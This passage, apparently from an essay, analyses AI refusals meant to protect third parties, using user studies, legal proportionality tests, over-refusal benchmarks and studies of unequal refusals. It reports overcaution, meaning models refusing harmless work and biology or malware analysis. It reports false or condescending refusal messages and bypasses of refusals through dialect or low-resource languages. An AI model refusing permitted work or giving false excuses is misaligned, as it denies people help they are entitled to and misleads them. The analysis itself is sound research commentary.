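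Another user was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right. The survey results may show the same pattern. Participants rated the refusals they read about on a scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, and the average was 3.49 out of 7 for short-term effects and 4.07 for long-term effects. Experiments that collect ratings seconds after a refusal could therefore miss some later acceptance. But those refusals were meant to protect the user, who could eventually benefit from them. The engineer gets no such benefit from a block that protects strangers, and may remember only that it took up an afternoon.

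Some of the users also wanted to be able to recognise a restriction. One said that gentle refusals, which change the subject without announcing it, may be easier on newcomers but become "camouflaged" for people who use the assistant a lot. She found blunt refusals shaming but preferred them in that respect, because she could at least tell that something she had said had set off the system. The high ratings for vague partial answers came from people who saw each type of refusal only once, so they may not reflect how frequent users would feel.

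Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, asked 22 creative writers to bring requests from their own work, such as turning two paragraphs into a story outline, to a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to refuse. The writers broadly agreed that a refusal should include an explanation and an alternative, but they disagreed about its tone. Those who regarded the AI as a tool preferred factual statements about its limits and heard remarks about what was appropriate as scolding, while some who wanted a collaborator found the same remarks caring. One writer who already knew how to do a task said that a refusal would just spoil the enjoyment.

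Qin and colleagues counted a writer as accepting a refusal if they became willing to reflect on how they used AI, instead of ignoring the refusal or switching to another system. This is a sensible measure of whether a refusal prompts reflection, but it is weak evidence of whether the writer thought the refusal was fair.

### A reason can work without being true

The explanations that raised satisfaction in Nahar and colleagues' experiment were false. The researchers assigned each refusal one of the two stock reasons, although the same AI models had already answered the same questions correctly and so did not lack information. Participants could not have known this, and the invented reasons raised their satisfaction ratings by more than half a point when refusals were rare.

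Something similar happened to the writers. The chatbot first carried out each writer's requests normally, then refused them, partly on the ground that an AI lacked the necessary human experience. One writer, who was refused feedback on a story about a real religion, concluded that the AI might have misled them into writing something the audience wouldn't like. But the refusal was scripted, so it wasn't evidence for that conclusion.

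The woman who disliked gentle refusals spoke more favorably of Replika, a companion app. She said it responds with "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic" instead of a hard refusal. This feels more positive to her because it puts the fault with the app. The message may be true, but if the company has decided that the app should avoid a subject, a more honest message would say so, and she would probably like it less.

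Li and colleagues draw on an older theory about excuses that helps to explain the pattern. A claim of inability puts the responsibility on the speaker, an appeal to rules puts it on an outside authority, and an appeal to ethics puts it on the person who asked. If users mainly want not to be blamed, they will tend to prefer claims of inability, whether or not inability is the real reason. The true reason for refusing the engineer doesn't fit this scheme neatly, because it blames a handful of other users. She might find it inoffensive, or she might resent being restricted because of what strangers do, and none of these studies can show which.

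Most of these studies tested reasons other than protecting third parties. Nahar and colleagues used missing or conflicting information as the reason, the mental health refusals were mostly for the user's own good, and the explanations given to writers were about the limits of AI and the value of doing their own work. Pasch's ethical refusals include some that protect third parties, but also some based on taste or legality. Only Zheng and colleagues clearly made harmful use the main reason, and they applied it to questions about diets and vaccines.

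Satisfaction would also be a poor guide to what the provider should do. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Zheng and colleagues' participants preferred full answers even when they were imagining a harmful purpose. A provider that set its rules by these ratings would help all 10,000 people who send the engineer's message, including the ten attackers. The ratings also leave out people like the pensioner whose savings are at risk, because the researchers surveyed only users or the professionals who treat them.

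People can also be angry about a rule they would have no good grounds to reject, or content with one that wrongs them if nobody tells them what it does. User reactions still matter. If a notice leaves the engineer feeling accused, that feeling is part of the burden the provider has to justify, and it is easier to remove than the block itself. Widespread anger at a particular refusal may also be a sign that the rule behind it is bad, as in the balanced diet example.

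### Testing a true third-party reason

To test whether people accept such a reason as fair, an experiment would need refusals that have real consequences for them. In a hypothetical study, researchers could pay security staff and students to analyse harmless practice files against a deadline, with a bonus for finishing. The assistant would block everyone at the same point, and any reason it gave would be the real one. Only the notice would differ between participants.

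| Notice | What it would test |
|---|---|
| We stopped this reply. | How people react without a reason |
| We stopped this reply because it did not pass our checks. | Whether an almost empty reason works as well as a real one |
| We stopped this reply because our rules limit help with malware. | Whether it is enough to cite a rule |
| We stopped this reply because a few people use such analyses to attack others, and we can't tell who they are. | The true third-party reason |
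| We stopped this reply because the assistant could not read your file. | Whether a false excuse does better than the truth |

Participants should rate fairness separately from satisfaction and frustration. The researchers should also check what people understood and what they did next, such as whether they wasted time converting a file that was already readable. They would then tell everyone the true reason and ask them to rate the refusal again. If the false excuse scored well at first but its ratings then fell sharply, the high scores depended on the lie. If ratings for the true reason held up, the provider would have good evidence that it loses little by being honest.

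The researchers should also vary how good the reason is, because people might give a high fairness score to any reason that sounds responsible. Some participants could read about a rule that blocks 9,990 honest people to stop ten attackers, and others about one that blocks ten honest people to stop 9,990 attackers. If both groups rated their rule equally fair, they would be responding to being given a reason without considering how good it was.

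Partial answers need to be tested the same way, with one version that admits something was left out and one that hides it. The researchers would have to ask people what they thought was missing before asking how much they liked the reply. The refusals should also recur over several weeks, with varied wording for some participants and identical wording for others, to show whether people tire of being refused or of reading the same sentence.

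Recruiting enough participants from the general public would be manageable. If fairness ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.8, which is a guess, about 200 people per notice, or 1,000 for all five, would give an 80% chance of detecting a true half-point difference between two notices. Detecting a quarter-point difference would take about 800 people per notice, and recruiting 4,000 security engineers is probably unrealistic. It would be easier to add a group of ordinary bank customers and ask how much risk to their savings they would accept so that engineers could get their answers.

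## When is a restriction proportionate?

Users' reactions can't settle whether the provider should have blocked the engineer's file. Judges face a similar question when a government limits some people's rights to protect others, and many use a four-stage proportionality test to answer it. A provider could apply the same test to its own rules.

### The test in Oakes and Bank Mellat

The best-known version comes from *R v Oakes*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 1986. A Canadian law presumed that anyone caught with illegal drugs intended to sell them, unless the accused proved otherwise. The court struck down the presumption because possessing a small amount of a drug is poor evidence of an intention to sell it. The judges in the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty’s Treasury (No 2)* (2013) used much the same test, which comes down to four questions:

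1. Sufficient aim: is the purpose important enough to justify restricting anyone?
2. Rational connection: does the restriction help to achieve that purpose?
3. Less intrusive means: could a milder measure achieve it about as well?
4. Fair balance: do the benefits outweigh the harm to the people restricted?

In October 2009, the UK Treasury ordered financial firms to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a major Iranian commercial bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. Hindering a nuclear weapons programme is an important aim, but the court set the order aside by five votes to four. The majority found that the risk of helping such a programme came with banking in general and that Bank Mellat posed no more of it than comparable banks, so singling it out was arbitrary and irrational. The dissenting judges allowed the Treasury more latitude and thought it had good reasons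 for not including every Iranian bank.

Nine senior judges can split five to four on the same facts, so the test won't give a provider a mechanical answer. But Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1* explains that whoever imposes a limit, usually the government, has to justify it. Courts generally expect strong evidence, though they may accept reason and logic where evidence is inconclusive or unobtainable. By that standard, the provider in the engineer's case would have to show that the block wasn't excessive.

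### Aim and connection

Protecting strangers from cyberattacks is an important enough aim. Canadian courts also require the stated aim to be specific and to be the real reason for the restriction, and they have traditionally not accepted cost or administrative convenience alone. If a provider blocks malware questions mainly because reviewing them properly would be expensive, it can't justify the block by the importance of preventing attacks. A private company may leave out a service that costs too much, but it should say that cost is the reason.

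Some refusals seem to lack a sufficient aim. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models help users get round rules that don't deserve obedience. Its 1,290 invented cases include a journalist facing authoritarian censorship, as well as a control group of requests to evade sound rules. Across 18 configurations, the models refused or deflected 75.4% of the requests to evade bad rules, and still did so 59.6% of the time when helping required no dangerous knowledge.

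Pattison and colleagues use the term "blind refusal" for models declining to help people break rules without regard to whether the rules are defensible. Ignorance doesn't fully explain this pattern, because the models discussed what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of the cases. If a landlord's policy unjustly discriminates against families, helping a tenant get around it usually wrongs nobody, so refusing doesn't protect a third party.

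The 75.4% figure somewhat overstates the problem. It counts replies that sent users to a lawyer or a complaints process, which may sometimes be the better advice. The automated judge also classified about 70% of the unhelpful replies as raising a separate harm, such as legal trouble for the user, although the researchers suspect it did so too readily. A real assistant also can't check whether an employer changed a rule retroactively. Refusing less often wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Grok 4 had the highest rate of helping users evade bad rules, at 58.0%, but it also helped with 33.5% of the requests to evade sound ones.

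The engineer's block has a good aim and probably a rational connection to it. This stage is easy to pass, because a Canadian government need only show that it is reasonable to suppose a limit may further its goal, and not every application of the limit has to do so. Blocking the engineer protects nobody, but blocking everyone who sends her message also blocks ten attackers, some of whom presumably have no good substitute. The provider would have a weaker case if its chat app blocked the file while its coding tool, running the same model, analysed it. Attackers would use the coding tool, and honest users who didn't know about it would go without the analysis.

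*BioFirewall* (2026) tested models on screening biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37 of 100 harmless sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 with 18, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. It is harder to see how these refusals protect others, because refusing to check a sequence mostly just leaves it unchecked and doesn't stop anyone from making it.

### How many harmless requests do models refuse?

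A provider can make a restriction less intrusive by blocking fewer honest users while still stopping as many attackers. Benchmarks of false refusals give some idea of how far providers could reduce wrongful blocking.

Early tests for over-refusal used harmless questions that sounded dangerous. XSTest had 250 prompts, including one asking for Harry Potter's criminal history. OR-Bench used 80,000 and found that the safest of 32 models also tended to refuse harmless requests most often. The correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. By 2025 these tests had become fairly easy. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported average refusal rates of 12.1% on XSTest and 6.2% on OR-Bench, but 40.5% on its own, harder prompts. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of the harder prompts.

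An ordinary user would not meet that 40.5% rate, because the benchmark tests difficult cases. Zhang and colleagues had one AI model write harmless prompts designed to look harmful, and kept only those that at least one of a pool of models refused. A suspicious program file is probably a difficult case too.

Models have since almost stopped making the easy mistakes. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, August 2026) found that six current models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest prompts but 15.2% to 45.2% of FalseReject prompts. On the hardest part of OR-Bench, the provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore caused nearly three-quarters of the missing answers. Training the model to judge requests better would not have recovered those, and it wouldn't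 unblock the engineer's file.

More refusals don't necessarily mean more protection. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models sets of three matched questions about protein design. The task stayed the same within each set, but the protein came from a human, from a dangerous germ, or from a source on the most tightly controlled lists, such as a toxin. The models refused 20.0% of the trials with the benign version, and their overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. To measure how well a model told the versions apart, the researchers used Youden's *J*, which in this setting is

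*J* = share of high-risk prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or nothing. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without catching more of the high-risk prompts. A provider in that position would struggle to defend its extra refusals, because it could return to a milder setting without losing any protection on this measure. The measure is flawed because all the matched questions describe plausible research, so refusing the high-risk version wasn't always right.

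An assistant can also restrict people less by giving a partial answer, which could provide most of what the engineer needs. Partial answers were rare in the replies that Li and colleagues collected, but Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models tended to hedge and still help with the high-risk biology questions.

### Trusted access as a less intrusive means

A restriction can only be targeted so precisely when honest users and attackers send the same words. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing a system or someone planning to break into it. OpenAI acknowledged that restrictions had "created friction for good-faith work" because of this ambiguity, and responded by using evidence about the person making the request.

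The scheme began as a pilot in February 2026 and has changed several times. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes an earlier version with three levels, all built on GPT-5.5. The current version is part of a programme called Daybreak, and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends that most defenders start with Daybreak's Blue tier. As of late November 2026, OpenAI offered these levels of access.

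| Level | Who can have it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | Secure code review, threat modelling and general defensive work, with the usual safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models for defensive work, including malware analysis |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with rare exceptions for individuals | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on the newest general models, for work such as authorised break-in tests |

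The engineer would need Blue. To apply on her own, she must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, turn on stricter account security, register a physical security key and pass an identity check. The key, a small device that proves she is the person signing in, presumably also makes a verified account harder to steal or sell. Approval isn't automatic, and if she gets it, she still has to switch on Daybreak, which is off by default.

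Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red. With Blue, the engineer would therefore have to choose between the newest models and the ones most likely to help with her file. OpenAI has reasons for caution. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* quotes the company as saying that reduced safeguards add risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". OpenAI also says that approval applies only to the authorised person or service, and only to particular projects, models and products.

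Verification is less intrusive than refusing everyone, at least for people who can get in. An attacker has to show identification and can lose access, while an honest user can eventually get help. But the engineer gives up some privacy, may have to buy a key, and could permanently lose her account if she loses every sign-in method and recovery key. OpenAI has also removed Blue access from some individuals because of a technical problem in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would get back in.

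Someone who can't wait could hire a security firm instead. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a partner route in which approved firms use the restricted models for customers, who never get direct access. The engineer would avoid the identity check, but her employer would have to pay another company and show it the file.

A provider doesn't have to choose a milder measure that would seriously weaken protection. The Department of Justice Canada says governments need not accept less effective alternatives, but should present evidence of why they rejected equally effective ones. A provider that offers no verification should therefore be able to explain why verification wouldn't work, for instance because attackers kept passing the checks. OpenAI's scheme makes it harder for other large providers to argue that verification is impractical. The scheme doesn't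 help people who can't get verified, such as users in regions where Daybreak is unavailable.

### Putting numbers on fair balance

Even the mildest workable restriction may do more harm than good. The following figures are invented to show how the comparison works.

Suppose that refusing all 10,000 senders stops four of the ten attackers, because the other six find help elsewhere. Each stopped attempt had a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Refusal therefore prevents

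4 × 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $40,000

of expected harm. Each of the 9,990 honest users loses $20 worth of time, which comes to $199,800. The restriction does about five times as much harm as good.

If a successful attack would cause $1 billion of harm, refusal prevents $40 million of expected harm and is easily worth it, even though the engineer, her message and her lost afternoon are unchanged.

In the earlier $1 million case, if a verification route spares 80% of the honest users, the others lose $39,960 in total, which is $40 less than the harm prevented. That $40 has to cover the cost of verification, and it comes to only half a cent for each of the 7,992 verified users. A $30 security key costs 30 cents per request even when spread over 100 requests that would otherwise be blocked. If one of the four attackers also passes the checks, the harm prevented falls to $30,000. On these figures,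 verification is much better than refusing everyone, but answering everyone may be better still.

The next table covers refusal without verification again. Each row changes one figure, keeps the others fixed, and gives the value at which refusing does as much harm as good.

| Input | Invented figure | Break-even value | How well anyone knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers among the 10,000 | 10 | About 50 | Poorly; providers see only those they catch |
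| Attackers stopped | 4 of 10 | None; stopping all ten prevents only $100,000 | Very poorly; refused attackers don't report what they do next |
| Chance that a stopped attempt would have done harm | 1% | About 5% | Very poorly |
| Harm if it did | $1 million | About $5 million | Roughly for common attacks, hardly at all for the worst ones |
| Cost to each honest user | $20 | About $4 | Poorly, but providers could ask users |

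A reasonable estimate of the chance of harm might be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The expected benefit would then be between $4,000 and $400,000, a range too wide to settle whether the restriction is proportionate. The calculation still helps a provider decide what to investigate. Surveying users who were refused would be cheap and could narrow the range for one of the figures. Finding out how many attackers succeed elsewhere is harder, but a provider could at least check whether rival models answer the same request.

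Whether a restriction is proportionate also changes over time. When OpenAI launched its scheme, it expected many cyber-capable models to become widely available soon, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. As these models improve, refusing requests stops fewer attackers but still delays honest users about as much. A provider should therefore reassess its restrictions as the alternatives change.

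Courts assess proportionality for themselves but may give some respect to the balance a public authority has struck, according to a case summary by Blackstone Chambers, a group of London barristers. An AI provider has a weaker claim to that respect, because nobody elected it and its fear of blame for an attack gives it an incentive to restrict too much.

### Objections to weighing

A person can put a price on an afternoon of lost work, but not sensibly on a journalist's ability to investigate a government, still less on a death. This is a good objection, but it applies mainly to fair balance. If a restriction protects nobody, or if the provider could replace it with a milder one that is equally safe, it fails without anyone having to price the losses. According to Canada's Department of Justice, the country's Supreme Court has found only one measure that passed every other stage and failed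 at the final balancing.

A provider that sets a threshold makes a trade-off, even if it never expresses it in money. In the example, it refuses about 2,500 honest users for every attacker it stops. The people responsible can ask whether they would defend that ratio for malware, and whether they would accept a different one for a pathogen, without deciding how to weigh users' lost time against lives.

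Contractualists would object to adding up 9,990 small losses. The provider can partly meet this objection by also looking at the people it burdens most. A single $20 loss is minor, but an analyst who loses $20 every week loses more than $1,000 a year and can complain about that on her own behalf.

An assistant also can't run the test in the middle of a conversation, because it doesn't know how many senders mean harm, what they could find elsewhere or how much harm the refusal does. The provider can do the calculation instead, using experiments and its records of blocked messages, complaints and confirmed abuse. For instance, it could loosen a low-risk rule for a random group of users and see whether confirmed abuse rises in that group. It can't do this safely with rules about pathogens, so there it has to rely more on expert judgement. The assistant can then apply the resulting rule and take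 account of whatever the user has told it.

The method's biggest weakness is how it handles rare catastrophes, because a large enough imagined disaster can justify any restriction. Suppose someone claims that each of the four stopped attempts had a one-in-ten-million chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. Nobody can prove the claim wrong, and it puts the expected benefit of refusing at $4 million, far more than the $199,800 cost.

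But if each of the 9,990 honest users had the same tiny chance of using the analysis to prevent a catastrophe of that size, refusing them would cost almost $10 billion in expectation. Neither figure deserves much weight unless someone can explain how the assistant's answer would help cause or prevent the catastrophe. Defenders and attackers could both plausibly use the analysis of malware that already exists. Instructions for making a deadly pathogen more contagious have a much clearer route to mass death, and far fewer people need them for defence. Strict limits on that kind of help can be proportionate even if the chance of disaster is small and uncertain, especially if biologists with a real need can apply for access.

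### The request or the rule?

If the provider had to justify each refusal separately, it could never justify refusing an honest user. Blocking the engineer prevents no harm, so it would fail the test, as would blocking the other 9,989 honest users. But the provider can't identify these users in advance, so the test applies mainly to the rule rather than to each refusal.

Canadian courts similarly apply the Oakes test to laws, but since 2012 they have preferred an administrative-law approach when reviewing an official's decision in a single case. Most restrictions by AI providers seem closer to laws. When Weidener and colleagues classified the reasons for refusals by Anthropic's models, 99.8% fell into the same safety-policy category. The researchers take this as a sign that the models use a few standard templates rather than reasoning about each case.

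A provider should be able to justify a restriction for each group of users it could easily have treated differently. It can't defend a crude rule by pointing out that the rule applies to everyone. If it knows which users it has verified, it can write one rule for them and another for the rest. A rule that is proportionate for anonymous new accounts may be excessive for verified security staff, who are far less likely to be attackers.

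Account suspensions are different because they target a particular person. In *Bank Mellat*, the Treasury's order was legislation, but it targeted one bank. By six votes to three, the UK Supreme Court held that the Treasury should have given the bank notice and a chance to respond before making the order. The majority accepted that a government can skip this step if consultation would be impractical or would defeat the order's purpose. The provider should likewise hear from the engineer before suspending her account, unless a warning would help an attack succeed. It should also have reasons that concern her own conduct and be able to explain why blocking the file wasn't enough.

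## Do restrictions fall equally on different users?

A restriction can be proportionate overall and still burden some honest users far more than others. Suppose an assistant wrongly refuses 2% of 900,000 harmless requests from one group and 6% of 100,000 from another. The overall rate is 2.4%, which doesn't show that the smaller group is wrongly refused three times as often. The average can also improve while the gap widens. If the provider halves only the larger group's rate, the overall rate falls to 1.5%, but the smaller group is now wrongly refused six times as often.

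### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. An assistant would discriminate directly if it analysed the engineer's file for a man but refused the same message from a woman because of her sex. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule to everyone that burdens one group more than others without adequate justification. If a provider unlocked malware analysis only for passport holders, the rule would shut out far more refugees than citizens.

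The UK's Equality Act 2010 bans both direct and indirect discrimination in services offered to the public, paid or free, which probably include AI assistants. It covers race (including nationality), sex, disability, religion and several other characteristics. A provider can defend a neutral rule that disadvantages one group by showing that the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, but it usually can't defend direct discrimination that way. EU directives ban both kinds of discrimination in services only for sex and for racial or ethnic origin, though national laws often go further.

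American law offers less protection. The main federal statute on access to businesses applies to places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, so it probably doesn't cover a chatbot. Another federal law forbids only intentional racial discrimination in contracts, so it wouldn't prohibit a neutral rule with unequal effects. Some state laws are broader.

None of these laws protects security engineers or employees of small firms as such. The engineer would have a legal claim only if the rule also disadvantaged a group that one of them covers. A provider can therefore treat her unfairly without breaking any of these laws.

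### Who the user seems to be

Researchers can test for direct discrimination by sending the same request with different descriptions of the sender. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, did this with GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. They opened each conversation with a short biography of the user, then made a sensitive request that the model refused only some of the time, such as asking how people cheat on tests. Across more than 225,000 requests, the user's politics made a large difference. When asked to argue for conservative positions, the model refused liberal users 76% of the time and conservative users 44% of the time. For liberal positions, it refused liberal users 40% of the time and conservative users 68%. It also refused women more often than men when they asked for dangerous or illegal information, and Asian-American users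 more often than users from other ethnic groups.

The evidence for the political result is stronger than the evidence about women. ChatGPT wrote the biographies itself, five for each group, and two sets written for the same race could produce significantly different refusal rates for dangerous information. So some of the gap between men and women may come from the particular biographies used.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, added a short user biography before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated user who was not a native English speaker, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B did not refuse these users more than usual. Claude was condescending or mocking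 in 43.74% of its refusals to less educated users. It told one that a question seemed outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Protecting third parties can't have been much of a reason for the refusals, since these were mostly exam questions.

Those models are now old, and newer studies give a more mixed picture. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 open-weight models to adopt an identity, then asked them to classify texts. When asked to rate offensive language, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and the later Llama 3.2 3B only 0.1%. Refusals rose in Google's Gemma models, from 0.2% for Gemma 7B to 13% for Gemma 2 9B. Black personas met the most refusals on average and white personas the second most, a pattern that prejudice against minorities alone doesn't explain. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier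 work overestimated the effect of identity and that the choice of model and task matters more.

Large gaps still appear in individual models. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had models answer a survey about abortion stigma as 627 invented people. Llama 3.1 8B refused at least once for 75.0% of those whose race was "Other" and 8.1% of those who were white. None of the other models refused.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two models to complete sentences from Wikipedia for users who stated their identity. Gemma 3 12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a man who said he was Black than one who said he was white. Qwen 3 refused no one. Only 38 of the 1,743 replies counted as refusals were policy blocks. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. This looks more like confusion than the effect of aggressive safety filters, which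 Haq and Saldías blame, though a user who has to ask twice is still worse off.

These newer studies mostly tested small open-weight models. They show that a provider can't assume its assistant treats people equally, but also that unequal treatment in someone else's model doesn't prove the provider's own model has the same problem.

### Language and dialect

People also reveal who they are by how they write. When Haq and Saldías gave Gemma some instructions in African American Vernacular English or Singlish, with no biography, it almost stopped refusing, which they call a "dialect jailbreak". But leaving out the biography probably explains most of the drop. A standard English instruction without a biography drew 95 evasive replies in roughly 2,200, compared with 116 for African American Vernacular English and 16 for Singlish.

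Current commercial models rarely refuse ordinary questions in languages other than English. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 open-ended medical questions to four of these models in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused none in English, six (1.5%) in Swahili and eight (2%) in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused two out of 3,600, neither in Swahili or Zulu, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) found that translating parts of harmless prompts into Spanish or Chinese had no statistically detectable effect on refusals, but it used only 50 prompts and could have missed a fairly large gap.

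The difference is much clearer for harmful requests, and it runs in the opposite direction. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused all 100 harmful prompts in English but only 7% in Somali. Gemma 2 9B, the most cautious of the four models in Somali, refused 60%. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes the same pattern in other languages with little training data, where models often answered harmful requests and still answered harmless ones.

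English speakers therefore face restrictions that an attacker may be able to avoid by translating the request. This possibility also weakens the case for the restrictions. Somali speakers may be harmed in another way, because a fraudster who writes in Somali is probably looking for Somali victims.

Equal refusal rates wouldn't guarantee equal service either. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 34 open-weight models on writing tasks and found that the models gave substantially worse answers to prompts in less fluent English.

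### Which leaders will a model criticise?

In a July 2026 study, the Oversight Board kept the user constant and varied the authorities being criticised. Researchers used an Australian internet address to ask ten models, in English, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about authorities in ten jurisdictions. The models refused 14% of requests about the five places where people can criticise the authorities freely, and 34% of requests about the five that punish such criticism.

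Asked five times for a flyer against each leader, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always wrote one against Donald Trump and King Charles III, and always refused for the king of Thailand, Saudi Arabia's crown prince and Xi Jinping. It told the user that it couldn't criticise the crown prince "or any other specific political leader", which was false. The gap is avoidable, because GPT-5.2 refused at nearly the same rate whether or not a place restricts political speech (23% and 24%), and Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests. The cause of the gap is unclear. Local law can't fully explain it, because Taiwan protects free speech and still had the fifth-highest refusal rate.

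ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story about the study, gives the example of a demonstrator in Brisbane who wants a flyer for a protest about events in China or Saudi Arabia. The people most likely to want such a flyer are presumably those with ties to the country, including exiles who left because they couldn't criticise its government. A rule against producing these flyers can therefore fall mainly on them, even if it never mentions nationality.

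In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five others on 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%, while the others refused 0% to 2.8% of the time. Models tended to refuse more in Chinese than in English, but the language mattered less than where the developer was based. The gap between the two groups shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, which counts against the idea that the Chinese models were simply less capable. The comparison can't prove that Chinese regulation caused the refusals, and most of the models date from 2023.

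Political restrictions sometimes block questions that aren't about politics. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Pan and Xu argue that politically informed users lose little, since they often ask sensitive questions just to test the system. People trying to learn the basic facts lose the most, and they are also the least likely to notice that something is missing.

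In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells the assistant never to avoid a topic solely because it is sensitive or controversial, and gives the Tiananmen Square massacre as an example. But this rule is only a guideline, the lowest level of authority in the Spec. OpenAI promises not to override its principles when it adapts its products to a country, though the promise covers only principles above the guideline level and makes an exception for complying with the law.

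### Who bears a restriction on a topic

Most restrictions that protect third parties apply to a topic regardless of who is asking, but they still burden some people more because people ask about different things. Weidener and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of their biology research prompts, GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 3.8%. A biologist's access to help therefore depends heavily on which model the laboratory uses, while a historian may never notice a difference.

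A question's topic can also be a proxy for a characteristic that equality law protects. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 20% of questions about reproductive health and 1% of all others. If 10% of women's questions and 2% of men's concern reproductive health, the assistant wrongly blocks 2.9% of women's questions and about 1.4% of men's. This happens even though the assistant never learns anyone's sex, so the provider couldn't detect the gap by swapping "I am a woman" for "I am a man" in test questions. The provider would have to look at what real users ask.

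### Who can get verified

Trusted access can move the burden from a whole profession to members who can't prove they belong to it. One factor in an earlier version of OpenAI's cybersecurity scheme was an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A company that protects thousands of customers can easily show this, but an engineer who looks after a few dozen laptops may not be able to.

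It makes sense to favour defenders who protect the most people if access is scarce, for instance because a provider can supervise only a few early users. But an applicant who protects more people isn't necessarily more honest. A large organisation may even be riskier, since it has more accounts that someone could steal or misuse. If the provider can safely offer malware analysis to every honest professional, the size of the engineer's employer is a poor reason to turn her down.

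Applying also takes more time per person on a smaller team. A ten-hour application works out to three minutes per analyst on a team of 200, but the engineer, who works alone, spends all ten hours herself. Freelancers, students and volunteers who maintain free software may have no employer to vouch for them, and a refugee may have no passport to scan.

Unequal treatment by country of residence is harder for a provider to fix. Sanctions and export controls can leave it no choice, as when the US government ordered Anthropic to shut out foreign nationals in June 2026. When the law doesn't require it, excluding a whole country because its identity documents are hard to check mostly punishes honest people for something they don't control. A provider could accept other evidence, such as a professional certificate, a record of reporting security flaws or a reference from someone it has already verified.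 It could also give unverified users part of the service, such as explaining what a hostile program does but not helping to change it.

### When may a provider treat users differently?

Some differences in treatment, such as those based on age, are easy to defend. OpenAI allows its rules to vary with characteristics such as age. Everyone is young for a while, so an age limit treats people roughly equally over a lifetime, and UK law on services doesn't protect under-18s from age discrimination. However, most age limits exist to protect the young user. A 17-year-old who sends the engineer's message isn't obviously more likely to attack somebody than an adult who sends it, so a provider that wanted to restrict teenagers to protect others would need evidence that teenagers pose a greater risk.

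Predicting malice from group statistics is much more controversial. Suppose one in 1,000 senders from country A means harm and three in 1,000 from country B. A supporter of using this information could argue that the alternatives, accepting more attacks or restricting everybody, are worse. But 997 of every 1,000 senders from country B are honest, and they did nothing to create the statistic. Attackers from country B could also pretend to be in country A, while honest users would have little reason to.

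The statistic may be wrong too, because a provider knows only about the attackers it catches. If both countries have the same share of attackers but staff investigate suspicious accounts from B three times as often, B will appear about three times as dangerous. The provider may then watch B even more closely.

Courts have sometimes ruled against treating people differently because of statistics about their group, even when the statistics were plausible. British immigration officers at Prague Airport used to question Roma travellers more sceptically than others because Roma were more likely to claim asylum on arrival. In 2004, the House of Lords held that this was direct racial discrimination. A security engineer's own record of defensive work is a much better basis for treating her differently than statistics about a group she belongs to.

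Providers also want assistants to adjust to context, so two people who send the same words may get different answers. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Uphold fairness" among OpenAI's published rules for its models. This rule is hard to apply because someone must decide which cases are alike. One common test is to change only the user's identity and see whether the reply changes. If it does, the provider should have to show that the identity affects the risk.

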